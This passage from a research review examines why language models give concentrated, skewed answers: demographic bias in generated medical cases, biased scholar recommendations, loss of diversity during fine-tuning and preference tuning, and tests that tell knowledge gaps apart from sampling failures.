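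Keough also matched the reference group more closely to the prompt, which described low-income people as enrolled in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Using low-income people on Medicaid as the reference, instead of all low-income people, reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 4.2.

Each model answered the same description 30 times, and Keough averaged the answers for each model and group before calculating standard errors. Counting every answer as a separate person would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

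The medical audits raise a similar question, because their 1,000 cases per disease come from only ten prompts. A thousand answers give a precise average for those ten prompts, but for a claim about medical teachers' prompts in general, the sample size is closer to ten. If the share of men varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average would be about 3.2 points, at least twice what 1,000 independent answers would give. An error of that size is far too small to explain the 40-point gap for heart failure, but it might explain a gap of five points.

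### Do the results hold with other prompts and models?

Zack and colleagues tested several changes to the prompt they gave GPT-4. Mentioning the United States made little difference, while mentioning Canada or Norway produced many more White patients for most diseases. Sarcoidosis patients were disproportionately Black and hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian whichever country the prompt named. Asking the model to consider how common the disease is in each group barely changed each group's share of the patients. Asking it to avoid bias produced more women and Black patients than the real figures for every disease. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no substantial effect.

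All the models in the two main audits now have successors. Xing and Gouliev (2026) published a partial replication, *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, covering GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used ten of the 18 conditions and generated 100 cases for each. In the system prompt, they told the models to assign demographics according to the epidemiological distributions, which made the request much less ambiguous than in the earlier audits. The race shares still differed significantly from the US figures for every model and condition.

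Xing and Gouliev rank the models by average chi-square statistic, from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and conclude that GPT-4.1 had the least bias in this task. But the ranking can depend on a single disease. The published p-values imply that prostate cancer contributes about a third of DeepSeek V3's total. Without it, DeepSeek V3 would average about 118 and GPT-4.1 about 127, which would reverse their order. Total variation distance would be a better basis for a ranking because rare groups can't dominate it.

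A second experiment in the same paper shows that a model that generates skewed patient cases doesn't necessarily diagnose patients unequally. Xing and Gouliev gave the models real case descriptions and changed only the patient's race. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences in how they ranked the most important diagnoses, although both had failed all ten tests on generated patients. Krieger and colleagues did find differences when they changed the patient's gender in 50 real patient notes. GPT-4o's accuracy differed significantly in 11 of them, and was lower for women in eight.

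The Chinese audit shows why each model needs its own test. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found no significant overall difference in ethnicity for diabetes, but the separate results were far apart:

| Diabetes cases | Ethnic minority patients |
|---|---|
| National survey | 7.5% |
| Qwen | 20.2% |
| Ernie | 2.1% |
| Baichuan | 0% |

The three models average about 7.4%, almost exactly the real figure, although none of them is close to it.

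The newest models in any of these medical audits are Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, both from December 2025, which Keough's study tested. The audits are therefore good evidence that the problem has persisted across several generations of models, but they don't measure how large it is in the models people use now.

### Recommended papers and scholars

Audits of academic recommendations have reached apparently opposite conclusions, largely because they compare the recommendations with different reference groups. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, and repeated each request three times. Using chi-square tests, they found no significant difference between the recommended scholars and the "real" ones in gender, race or whether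 they came from a developed country.

The "real" scholars are about 50 prominent people per field, not all the field's authors. The researchers selected them by citation counts and manual screening. This benchmark suits a request for important scholars, but it can't show whether the models favour men compared with everyone who publishes, because it is itself mostly male.

The benchmark's list of important machine-learning papers also includes some that aren't about machine learning, such as a classification of surgical complications and a checklist for reporting interviews and focus groups. A model that correctly left these out would lose marks. That may partly explain why only 15% of GPT-4o's recommended papers and 20% of Claude's counted as correct.

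The lack of significant differences is also weak evidence of a match. With 50 names on each list, the shares of a group that makes up about half the names would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The data on race are especially uncertain because the researchers inferred race from names, and their methods often disagreed. One alternative method's agreement scores were 0.33 to 0.38, below the researchers' own standard of 0.6.

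The results for papers also depend on the reference. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward highly cited work, even though the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the benchmark list. These findings can both be true because the benchmark consists of exceptionally well-cited papers. However, the researchers counted any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false, which makes the bias harder to judge.

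In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models to recommend physicists and compared the names with everyone who had published in American Physical Society journals. Relative to that population, the models overrepresented men and White scholars and underrepresented Asian scholars. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the population but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

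But many of the prompts, such as one for the five most influential experts in physics, did not call for a cross-section of authors. If influential physicists are more likely than other authors to work in the United States, even a perfect list would differ from the population. The gap therefore combines real differences in prominence with any preference the models add. Comparing the recommended physicists with other authors who have similar citation counts would help separate the two.

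The base rate also varies by field. Women make up 32% of authors in physics education research but 14% in condensed matter and materials physics, so a single figure for all of physics would be wrong for both.

A follow-up, *Whose Name Comes Up? II* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), tested whether users of newer models could correct the imbalance. It collected recommendations from 22 models between December 2025 and January 2026, using the same population of physicists. Raising the temperature made the answers less valid and less consistent but hardly changed how well they represented different groups. Asking for a more diverse list increased diversity, but more of the names were wrong. Web search, tested on Gemini models, improved accuracy but moved the gender balance further from the population's.

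*Whose Name Comes Up? III* (2026), by Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, is a third study, and it found that the wording of the prompt had a large effect. According to a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the study tested 43 models across six disciplines and varied the language, location and role in the prompt. How closely the lists matched the population depended mainly on the field, the seniority requested and the length of the list, while the diversity of the names depended mainly on the location. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate but uniform lists of highly productive scholars, and prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists.

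## How training concentrates answers

The audits tested finished models, so they can't show when in training a model began to repeat itself. Researchers can look for that point in models whose developers publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy, after each stage. In most of these releases, the developers first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the base model. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the reply that raters preferred more probable relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning, often with rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right.

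### What the base model already favours

Parikh ran the 96 census prompts on checkpoints of three open models from the Allen Institute for AI, 20 times per prompt at each stage. A base model often doesn't answer such a prompt, because it may continue "Name a tree" with more quiz questions, so Parikh also read the probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers from the 105-model panel and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability.

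The base models ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% for a random ranking. For the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

So the favourites were largely in place before chat training. The test can't show that "oak" is a base model's most likely answer among all possible words, because every candidate came from the panel.

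### The jump at supervised fine-tuning

When Parikh sampled actual answers, the share that matched the panel's favourite rose most at SFT in all three models, as the table shows.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After SFT | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After DPO | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The change at the first step is partly an artefact, because it includes learning to answer the question at all. The variety of answers within each model followed a similar pattern. For OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 at SFT, equivalent to going from about nine equally frequent answers to two and a half. The two later stages lowered it only to 1.15 and then 1.09 bits.

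One favourite emerged during SFT. Asked about 200 times to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never said "serendipity". After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those show a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. These tool examples may explain the preference, but nobody has retrained the model without them to check. The word's share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so later training can also weaken a favourite.

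### A mismatch that grows at every stage

Jang and colleagues found a different pattern in an older model from the same institute, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They stated a target distribution in the prompt, such as a fair coin or a 70–30 split, and measured the total variation distance between it and the distribution of 200 answers. Averaged over five targets, the distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The last increase is small enough to be chance in a single run, but a second run with a different random seed gave the same order.

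A model that always gave one of the most probable answers would average 0.54 on these targets. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B matched what such a model would score on every target, while its base version scored 0.20. The effect doesn't require RLHF, since the tuned version of Mistral 7B, whose developer describes SFT but no RLHF, scored 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base version.

Two further experiments link the change to instruction tuning rather than to extra training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen model and was then trained on trillions of tokens that aren't instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's.

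In the other experiment, Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version. They then added different fractions of this difference back to the base model, using the same prompt each time.

| Fraction of the update | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
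| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Applying a quarter of the update had no measurable effect on OLMo-2, but beyond that the distance rose steadily. The bottom row goes past any released model, so it is better evidence about the direction of the update than about models people use.

### Why the studies disagree about the stage

The census results point to SFT, but in OLMo-2 the step at DPO (0.090) was slightly larger than at SFT (0.085). Several differences between the tests could explain this discrepancy.

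The census table measures agreement with other models. If a checkpoint outputs "maple" 60% of the time and a later one outputs it 95% of the time, the model has become more repetitive without agreeing more with the panel, whose answer is "oak". This can't be the whole explanation, because entropy in the census also changed little after SFT.

Prompting also affects how large the first step appears. Parikh sampled the base models without examples, which exaggerates the step. Jang and colleagues gave their base models three solved examples, which showed what an answer should look like.

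The requests also differ in whether they specify a distribution. A model can satisfy "Name a tree" with the same tree every time, but a request for a 70–30 split concerns a whole set of replies. DPO and reinforcement learning usually score replies one at a time, and the likelier option looks like a good reply each time. Further training of this kind could plausibly keep making the model worse at producing such splits after its answers to simple requests have settled.

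Even within one family, models may lose variety at different training stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two models from the same family, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety at SFT, while Instruct lost most at DPO. A third model in the family, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, typically kept over 90% of the base model's variety.

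Other work attributes more of the narrowing to preference tuning. Parikh cites a 2026 paper by Mingyi Liu that uses a different measure and finds the narrowing at that stage. Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so each stage roughly halved it. By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu in the census barely changed at DPO.

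None of these studies fully isolates the effect of one training stage. DPO always acted on a model that SFT had already changed, so the figures show where the losses accumulated, not what DPO would do alone. The training recipe clearly matters, though. Two DeepSeek models in the census, v3-0324 and v3.2, descend from the same base, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and v3.2 did so in 7.

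### Why imitation can narrow the answers

The SFT objective does not itself favour repetition. If answer i makes up a share pᵢ of the example replies and the model gives it probability qᵢ, SFT minimises −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. If 30% of the trees in the examples were oaks, a model that fitted them perfectly would say "oak" 30% of the time. The most likely cause of repetition is therefore the examples, which may cover a much narrower range than the web pages the base model learned from.

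Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found evidence for this in stories beginning "Once upon a time". They had a language model label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, then calculated the entropy of the labels. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied with size among the tuned versions.

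The released models had been through more than SFT, so that comparison can't isolate SFT's effect. But the researchers also fine-tuned models themselves, and variety fell as they added examples. Variety was also lower in models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely. Both results make sense if the models were learning the narrow content of the examples along with the skill of answering, and larger models learned that content more thoroughly.

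Their remedy separates the two. They add short labels for topic and content to the pretraining documents, so that the base model learns to generate a label and then a matching text. During SFT they train only the text, not the choice of labels. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap between a tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base.

### How a taste for familiar text sharpens the answers

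Preference tuning can narrow answers even when the model learns exactly what raters want. Zhang and colleagues trace this to *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text when two replies are equally good. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they have seen before and are more likely to believe text that is easy to process.

Their argument starts from the standard objective for RLHF. Training looks for the probabilities P(y) that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model's probabilities P₀(y). The penalty is the KL divergence from P to P₀, multiplied by a constant β:

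Σ P(y)R(y) − β Σ P(y) ln(P(y) ÷ P₀(y)).

The best solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives R(y) − β[ln(P(y) ÷ P₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0. Solving for P(y) gives

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β),

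where ∝ means "proportional to". The tuned model keeps the reference probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Now suppose the reward is an answer's true quality, T(y), plus a bonus for familiarity. Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the logarithm of the base model's probability and write the bonus as α ln P₀(y). Since exp(α ln P₀(y) ÷ β) is just P₀(y) raised to the power α ÷ β, the solution becomes

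P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^γ × exp(T(y) ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β.

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base probability raised to a power above 1, which favours answers that were already common.

Three equally good answers might have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, each probability is raised to the power of 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 when rescaled to add up to 1. The effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to 1.6, even though the raters had no view about which answer was right.

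#### The evidence for the bonus

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

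The estimates are good evidence that α is above zero in this dataset, but their size is less useful. They are based on log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't be put into the formula to predict the power for a real model. Some of the bonus may also reflect good writing, because equally correct replies can differ in quality, and a clearly written reply may be both more helpful and more probable.

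The derivation makes further assumptions:

- The familiarity bonus is proportional to the logarithm of the base probability.
- The competing answers are equally good, or nearly so.
- Training reaches the best solution of the objective.
- The reference model is the base model.

The reference is usually the model after SFT. If SFT had already produced probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and raters still favoured what was familiar to the base model, the same bonus would raise the first to 0.92 and lower the others to 0.07 and 0.01.

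A power above 1 also never changes the order of equally good answers. This fits the census finding that base models already favour "oak" and the rest, but not the rise of "serendipity" from no answers to first place. The power can't explain any narrowing during SFT either, because SFT uses no ratings.

### Concentrated answers as the optimum

Even without typicality bias, the same formula can produce very concentrated answers. Training multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(d ÷ β), where d is the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the ratio by about 7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies it by about 148. So if a reward model scores one state slightly above another for no good reason, the higher-scoring state can become far more common. If the rewards are equal, the reference model's imbalance remains.

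Skobelev and colleagues summarise work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that common choices of reward and penalty have optimal solutions concentrated around a single peak. In those cases, better optimisation leads towards repetition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the average-reward term of the objective. Average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring answer, and if several answers tie for best, spreading the probability among them doesn't increase it. The KL penalty only counteracts this concentration. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that the answers' final probabilities are proportional to their rewards.

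*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. However, its proof shows only that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, which is a very weak guarantee. Suppose a reference model names all fifty US states equally often, one state scores one point more than the others, and β is 0.1. The tuned model would name that state 99.8% of the time, and a tester making 500 calls would probably see at most one answer naming any of the other 49.

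### Why a higher temperature doesn't undo it

A temperature of 1/γ raises probabilities to the power γ, so applying a temperature of γ to the tuned model restores P₀(y) in its formula. It also weakens the quality factor from exp(T(y) ÷ β) to exp(T(y) ÷ (α + β)). With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, an invalid answer whose true quality is one point lower than that of an equally familiar valid one is about 22,000 times less probable before the temperature change. At a temperature of 3, it is only 28 times less probable. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that would be wrong at any given step, so their combined probability can grow quickly with temperature.

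Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the problem with two properties that a model's token probabilities would need:

- **Order calibration:** every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- **Shape calibration:** each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it.

Four of the fifty US states begin with "New". If "New" is a single token, a model that names each state equally often would start its answer with that token 8% of the time.

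In open-ended writing, a token's rank often fails to predict the quality of the text that follows. Researchers had Qwen3.5-35B write a story beginning with "In" and forced it to use lower-ranked tokens next. The token ranked 507th, "ebriated", led to a story that began "Inebriated by the scent of rain", which a judging model scored 10 out of 10. The token ranked 508th, a pair of Chinese characters, led to a score of 5, while "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to another 10. No rank cutoff can separate the good tokens from the bad ones when they are mixed like this. The judging model agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time.

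For US states, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranks valid answers above invalid ones but assigns the states uneven probabilities. A cutoff of the right size therefore let it reach full validity and diversity. Raising the temperature alone couldn't, because too much probability moved to invalid replies before the states became almost equally likely.

Even when a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, adjusting the temperature can fail to make its answers both valid and diverse, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model must produce a random digit, the ten digits hold the top ten ranks, and each token is less probable than the one above it by a fixed factor. For 99% of the answers to be digits, that factor has to be about 0.63. The digits' probabilities are then so uneven that, measured by the exponential of entropy, they are equivalent to only 5.6 equally likely digits out of a possible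 ten, a diversity of 0.56. Over three digits in a row, validity is 97% but diversity falls to 0.18.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under the same kind of steady decline, as validity approaches 1, the upper limit on diversity approaches (1/2)^n, where n is the number of steps with a choice of valid tokens. Real probabilities don't follow this pattern exactly, and the researchers leave open which stage of training gives them their shape.

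### Fine-tuning toward a target

If SFT teaches a model the spread of its examples, training on examples with the right spread should correct the spread of its answers. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on the four small models whose survey answers and programs they had compared with people's. Each training example paired a demographic description and a survey question with one real respondent's answer. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

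The table shows the median collision ratio on the US General Social Survey. The ratio is 1 when the model's answers match each other as often as people's do.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest during the experiment | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

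The middle column covers models trained on different amounts of data, from a handful of examples upwards. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level of concentration on all three surveys. The bottom row shows that training on a small dataset can make a model more repetitive. Qwen3.5-2B started almost exactly at the human level, but a little fine-tuning made it more than twice as repetitive as people before more data brought it back.

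The evidence that fine-tuning also corrects answers that are too varied comes from programming, because no survey median started far below 1. In programming, the medians for the two Qwen models started below 1 and those for the two Gemma models started above it. After training on accepted human solutions, all four medians moved closer to 1, and they also did so when the researchers compared only the problems they could score both before and after training.

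The survey models hadn't simply memorised individual people. Measured against respondents the researchers hadn't used for training or for deciding when to stop training, the median ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08. The median total variation distances fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28, and some of the remaining distance is noise from groups with as few as five answers. These checks held out people rather than questions, so they don't show that a model would match the population on a question it wasn't trained on.

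Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples reduced the variety of a model's answers, while Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples restored it. The results are compatible because in both cases the variety of the model's answers moved toward that of its examples. Springer's examples were less varied than the base model's own output, while Skobelev's came from thousands of people who disagreed.

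Skobelev and colleagues split the expected collision gap of a preference-tuned model into two parts. The first is the difference between the trained model and the best solution of its objective, which can shrink with more data. The second is the difference between that best solution and the population, which comes from the objective and remains however many ratings the developer collects. A developer who fits a model to survey answers and then applies ordinary preference tuning could therefore narrow the model's answers again.

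## What a mismatch shows about memorisation, bias and sampling

Most testers can't follow a model through its training. They have only its answers, and several different faults can produce the same lopsided counts. Suppose a model receives the prompt "Choose a US resident at random and name the state they live in" in 500 separate calls. It answers "California" 435 times, names eleven other states a few times each and never names the remaining 38. There are four main explanations:

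- The model never learned the missing states.
- It learned them but doesn't recall them without help.
- It learned the wrong shares, so its picture of where Americans live is skewed.
- It has roughly the right shares, but its answers don't follow them.

The first explanation is not credible for US states, but it is a serious possibility for villages or little-known physicists. More than one explanation can be true at once. As in the right-handed example, the model may be giving its best guess about one person, which is a fault only if the prompt clearly asked for a random draw. Each explanation predicts a different result when the tester changes the question.

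### Two meanings of "memorised"

People often say a model has "memorised" the answers it repeats, but the word has two meanings. In the strict sense, a model has memorised text if it can reproduce the passage word for word. The usual test is to give the model the start of a document from its training data and check whether it continues with the exact text. In the looser sense, a model has memorised an item if it recalls that item much more readily than others, typically because the item appeared often in training.

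Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, explain why the strict test doesn't suit every kind of knowledge. They studied how well models recall researchers' co-authors. A set of names has no fixed wording or order to reproduce, so they measured the share of a researcher's real co-authors that a model could name.

Repeating "California" 435 times doesn't show whether a model has copied its training text in the strict sense, because a single common word could come from millions of pages. Evidence of copying requires a long passage that matches the training text. A mismatch can be a sign of too little memorisation. If a model answers "New York" for every politician whose birthplace it can't recall, it overuses New York because it has memorised too few birthplaces.

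### Ask for the distribution in one call

The tester can check whether the model has the right shares by asking it to describe the distribution, for example by giving the percentage of US residents who live in each state. If the description is close to the base rates, the model has the information, even if its separate answers are far from them.

Jang and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o. They gave it five target distributions, such as a 70–30 split, and asked for one answer per call. The total variation distance between the answers and the target averaged 0.52, close to the 0.54 a model would get by always giving one of the most likely answers. They then asked for the probabilities in a single call and had a program draw from those, which reduced the average to 0.03. Asking for lists of 20 answers in the right proportions worked equally well.

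They also tried to correct the separate answers. They told the model how lopsided its earlier answers had been, warned it about the problem by name, showed it 20 examples in the right proportions and had it reason step by step. None of these changes brought the average distance below 0.43.

However, the prompts stated all five targets, so the accurate descriptions show only that GPT-4o could repeat numbers it had been given. A separate experiment tested what the model had learned, using 100 five-option questions from Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4o answered each question 100 times, playing a person with a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. It also estimated, in one call per question, how the public as a whole had answered.

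| Task for GPT-4o | Distance of separate answers | Distance of description |
|---|---|---|
| Five targets stated in the prompt | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 100 survey questions | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The survey results point to two faults. GPT-4o's estimate of public opinion was inaccurate, at a distance of 0.22, and its separate answers were about twice as far off. Chance explains little of this, since 100 perfect draws from five options would be off by less than 0.1 on average.

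Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main reason the separate answers were poor. If it were, they should have been worst on the questions that GPT-4o described worst, but the errors in the answers and the descriptions were almost unrelated across the 100 questions (correlation 0.008). Even on the 25 questions with the worst descriptions, the descriptions were closer to the survey (0.34) than the separate answers were (0.49).

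The comparison is imperfect because the model played a person in only one condition. When Jang and colleagues took the personal details from people who had answered each question, the separate answers were no closer to the survey (0.48). So the wrong mix of people didn't cause the mismatch, but the model may still have been answering as a stereotype of each person.

Varying the prompt gave further evidence that the error came from the draw. Between calls, the researchers changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In a similar test of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the distance between its pooled answers and its own description fell from 0.51 to 0.29. The answers were then closer to that description than to an even spread, so the changes did more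 than add random noise.

#### The same fault in token probabilities

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors, found without sampling any answers. In one prompt, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was about 50%.

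Red is narrowly the best guess, so this example could be best-guess behaviour. But GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, often favoured whichever colour came first in the prompt, regardless of the numbers, which is not a sensible way to guess. The study supports the explanation, but all its models are now old, so it doesn't show how common the fault is today.

#### Supplying the right shares

The tester can also put the real shares in the prompt and ask for separate answers again. If the answers now match those shares, the model probably had the wrong shares before. If they are still far off, the model is failing to sample in proportion to the shares, whether or not its own were right. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to return A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it returned A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it returned B in all 200, so it was using the percentages only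 to choose which answer to repeat.

An audit of bias may find that a model describes a disease as equally common in men and women but makes nine out of ten patients male when it writes cases. Its users still get a skewed set of cases. If only the sampling is skewed, a program can fix this by picking each patient's sex at random, using the rates the model described, and putting it in the prompt. The rates have to come from an outside source if the model's description is skewed too.

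### Verbalized sampling and web text

Zhang and colleagues developed a version of this method called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each. They tested it on 40 questions like "Name a US state", each with at least 20 valid answers. For each question, they collected 100 answers per method from eight models and compared how often each answer appeared with its count in RedPajama, the collection of web pages they had used for the state names.

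| Prompt | KL divergence | Valid items that came up | Answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 14.43 | 10% | 100% |
| 20 answers per call | 4.27 | 64% | 96% |
| 20 answers per call, with probabilities | 3.50 | 67% | 96% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list, since adding probabilities accounts for only 0.77 of the total drop of 10.93. The scores depend only on how often each answer appeared, so they don't use the probabilities themselves. If no list repeats an item, five lists of 20 can't give any item more than 5% of the answers, whatever the model has learned.

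The figure of 14.43 also depends heavily on smoothing, because 90% of the valid items never came up. The rise in coverage from 10% to 67% is easier to interpret.

The researchers did use the probabilities in another test, with the prompt "Name a US state". In 500 separate calls, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95% of the time, "Texas" 4.8% and "Ohio" once. But when it listed every state with a probability, the averages over ten calls were close to the text counts, as GPT-4.1's had been. The KL divergence was 0.12, compared with 16.16 for the separate answers.

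The published comparison understates how far the separate answers were from an even spread. It gives a KL divergence of 0.89, but this compares the answers with an even spread over only the three states that Claude named. Compared with an even spread over all fifty states, the divergence would be 3.7.

Zhang and colleagues describe the state test as a proof of concept. The result suggests that Claude had retained something like the frequencies in web text, although its separate answers didn't reflect them. But a description that closely matches web text can still misrepresent the population.

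Matching a population better may not improve predictions about individuals. The same researchers had models play people being asked to donate to charity, and compared the results with 200 real conversations. With one form of verbalized sampling, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations fell from 0.39 to 0.20, but the average error per conversation barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.63.

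### How far to trust a description

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) show why a clear and repeatable description isn't necessarily accurate. They described a traveller and a departure airport to open-weight models and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. They repeated each request up to 20 times. For each model, the five most likely destinations in the pooled results usually stopped changing after a few calls.

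The top destination often differed between models. Across 20 traveller descriptions, Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters gave the same top destination only 30% of the time. On average, their top-five lists shared at most about one airport.

The researchers measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on KL divergence but is symmetric and always finite. It averaged 0.36 between these two models and 0.47 to 0.50 between either of them and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Adding a traveller description to the prompt changed the 70-billion-parameter model's distribution by only 0.13. Changing the traveller's age had a larger effect, 0.33, so the answers depended on the prompt as well as the model.

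The study had no data on real travellers, so it can't show which model was most accurate. But two models' descriptions of the same travellers can't both be close to the truth when they differ this much. Descriptions can also be too concentrated, just as separate answers can. For flights from Indianapolis, 20 descriptions from the 70-billion-parameter model gave some probability to only 32 airports and left out at least 267 others.

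Before relying on a model's description, a tester should try the same format on a similar question with a known answer. If the model can't give the population shares of Canada's provinces, its figures for a less familiar country should be given little trust. The tester should also ask for the description several times, in several wordings. If the descriptions agree, the answer is stable, but the tester still needs outside data to check whether it is right.

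### Forbid the favourite

Another quick test is to rule out the most common answer. In the California example, the tester would add "Do not answer California" and compare the new answers with the population shares of the other 49 states. Texas should then get about 10.5% of the answers.

If the answers now match those shares, the problem was specific to California. If they all change to Texas, the model's probabilities fall steeply from one item to the next, and removing the top item just makes the second the usual answer.

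Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually moved to another favourite:

| Request | Favourite | New favourite when the prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 37 (52%) |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 3 (71%) |
| Letter of the alphabet | G (47%) | K (15.5%) |

GPT-4o never gave a forbidden answer in these 600 calls. The numbers it gave were still heavily concentrated when 42 was forbidden, so something specific to 42 can't be the whole explanation. The letters spread out much more, and 22 of the other 25 came up when G was forbidden. Their distance from an even spread was still 0.49, compared with about 0.14 for a perfect sampler.

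The test also shows that a model can produce items it rarely or never gave before. When told not to answer 7, GPT-4o gave seven different numbers, up from four. A tester can keep forbidding whichever answer is now most common. If valid states keep appearing, the model didn't omit them earlier for lack of knowledge.

Asking for something unusual is a different test because it changes which answers are appropriate. When Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit", the models gave durians and rambutans. Those answers show which fruits the models associate with "unusual", not which ones they would name if they couldn't say "apple".

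The second most common ordinary answer may be a better guide to what happens when the favourite is forbidden. In the census, Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than carrots. Forbidding the favourite in these categories will probably produce another heavily repeated answer.

### Cue the missing items

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may never have learned the right answer, or it may have learned it and failed to recall it. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tried to separate the two by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact.

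They counted a fact as learned if the model could fill in the missing fact in a passage like those in its training text. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer plain questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. For a birthplace, that would mean asking both where a person was born and who was born in that place. Multiple-choice versions tested whether the model could recognise the answer.

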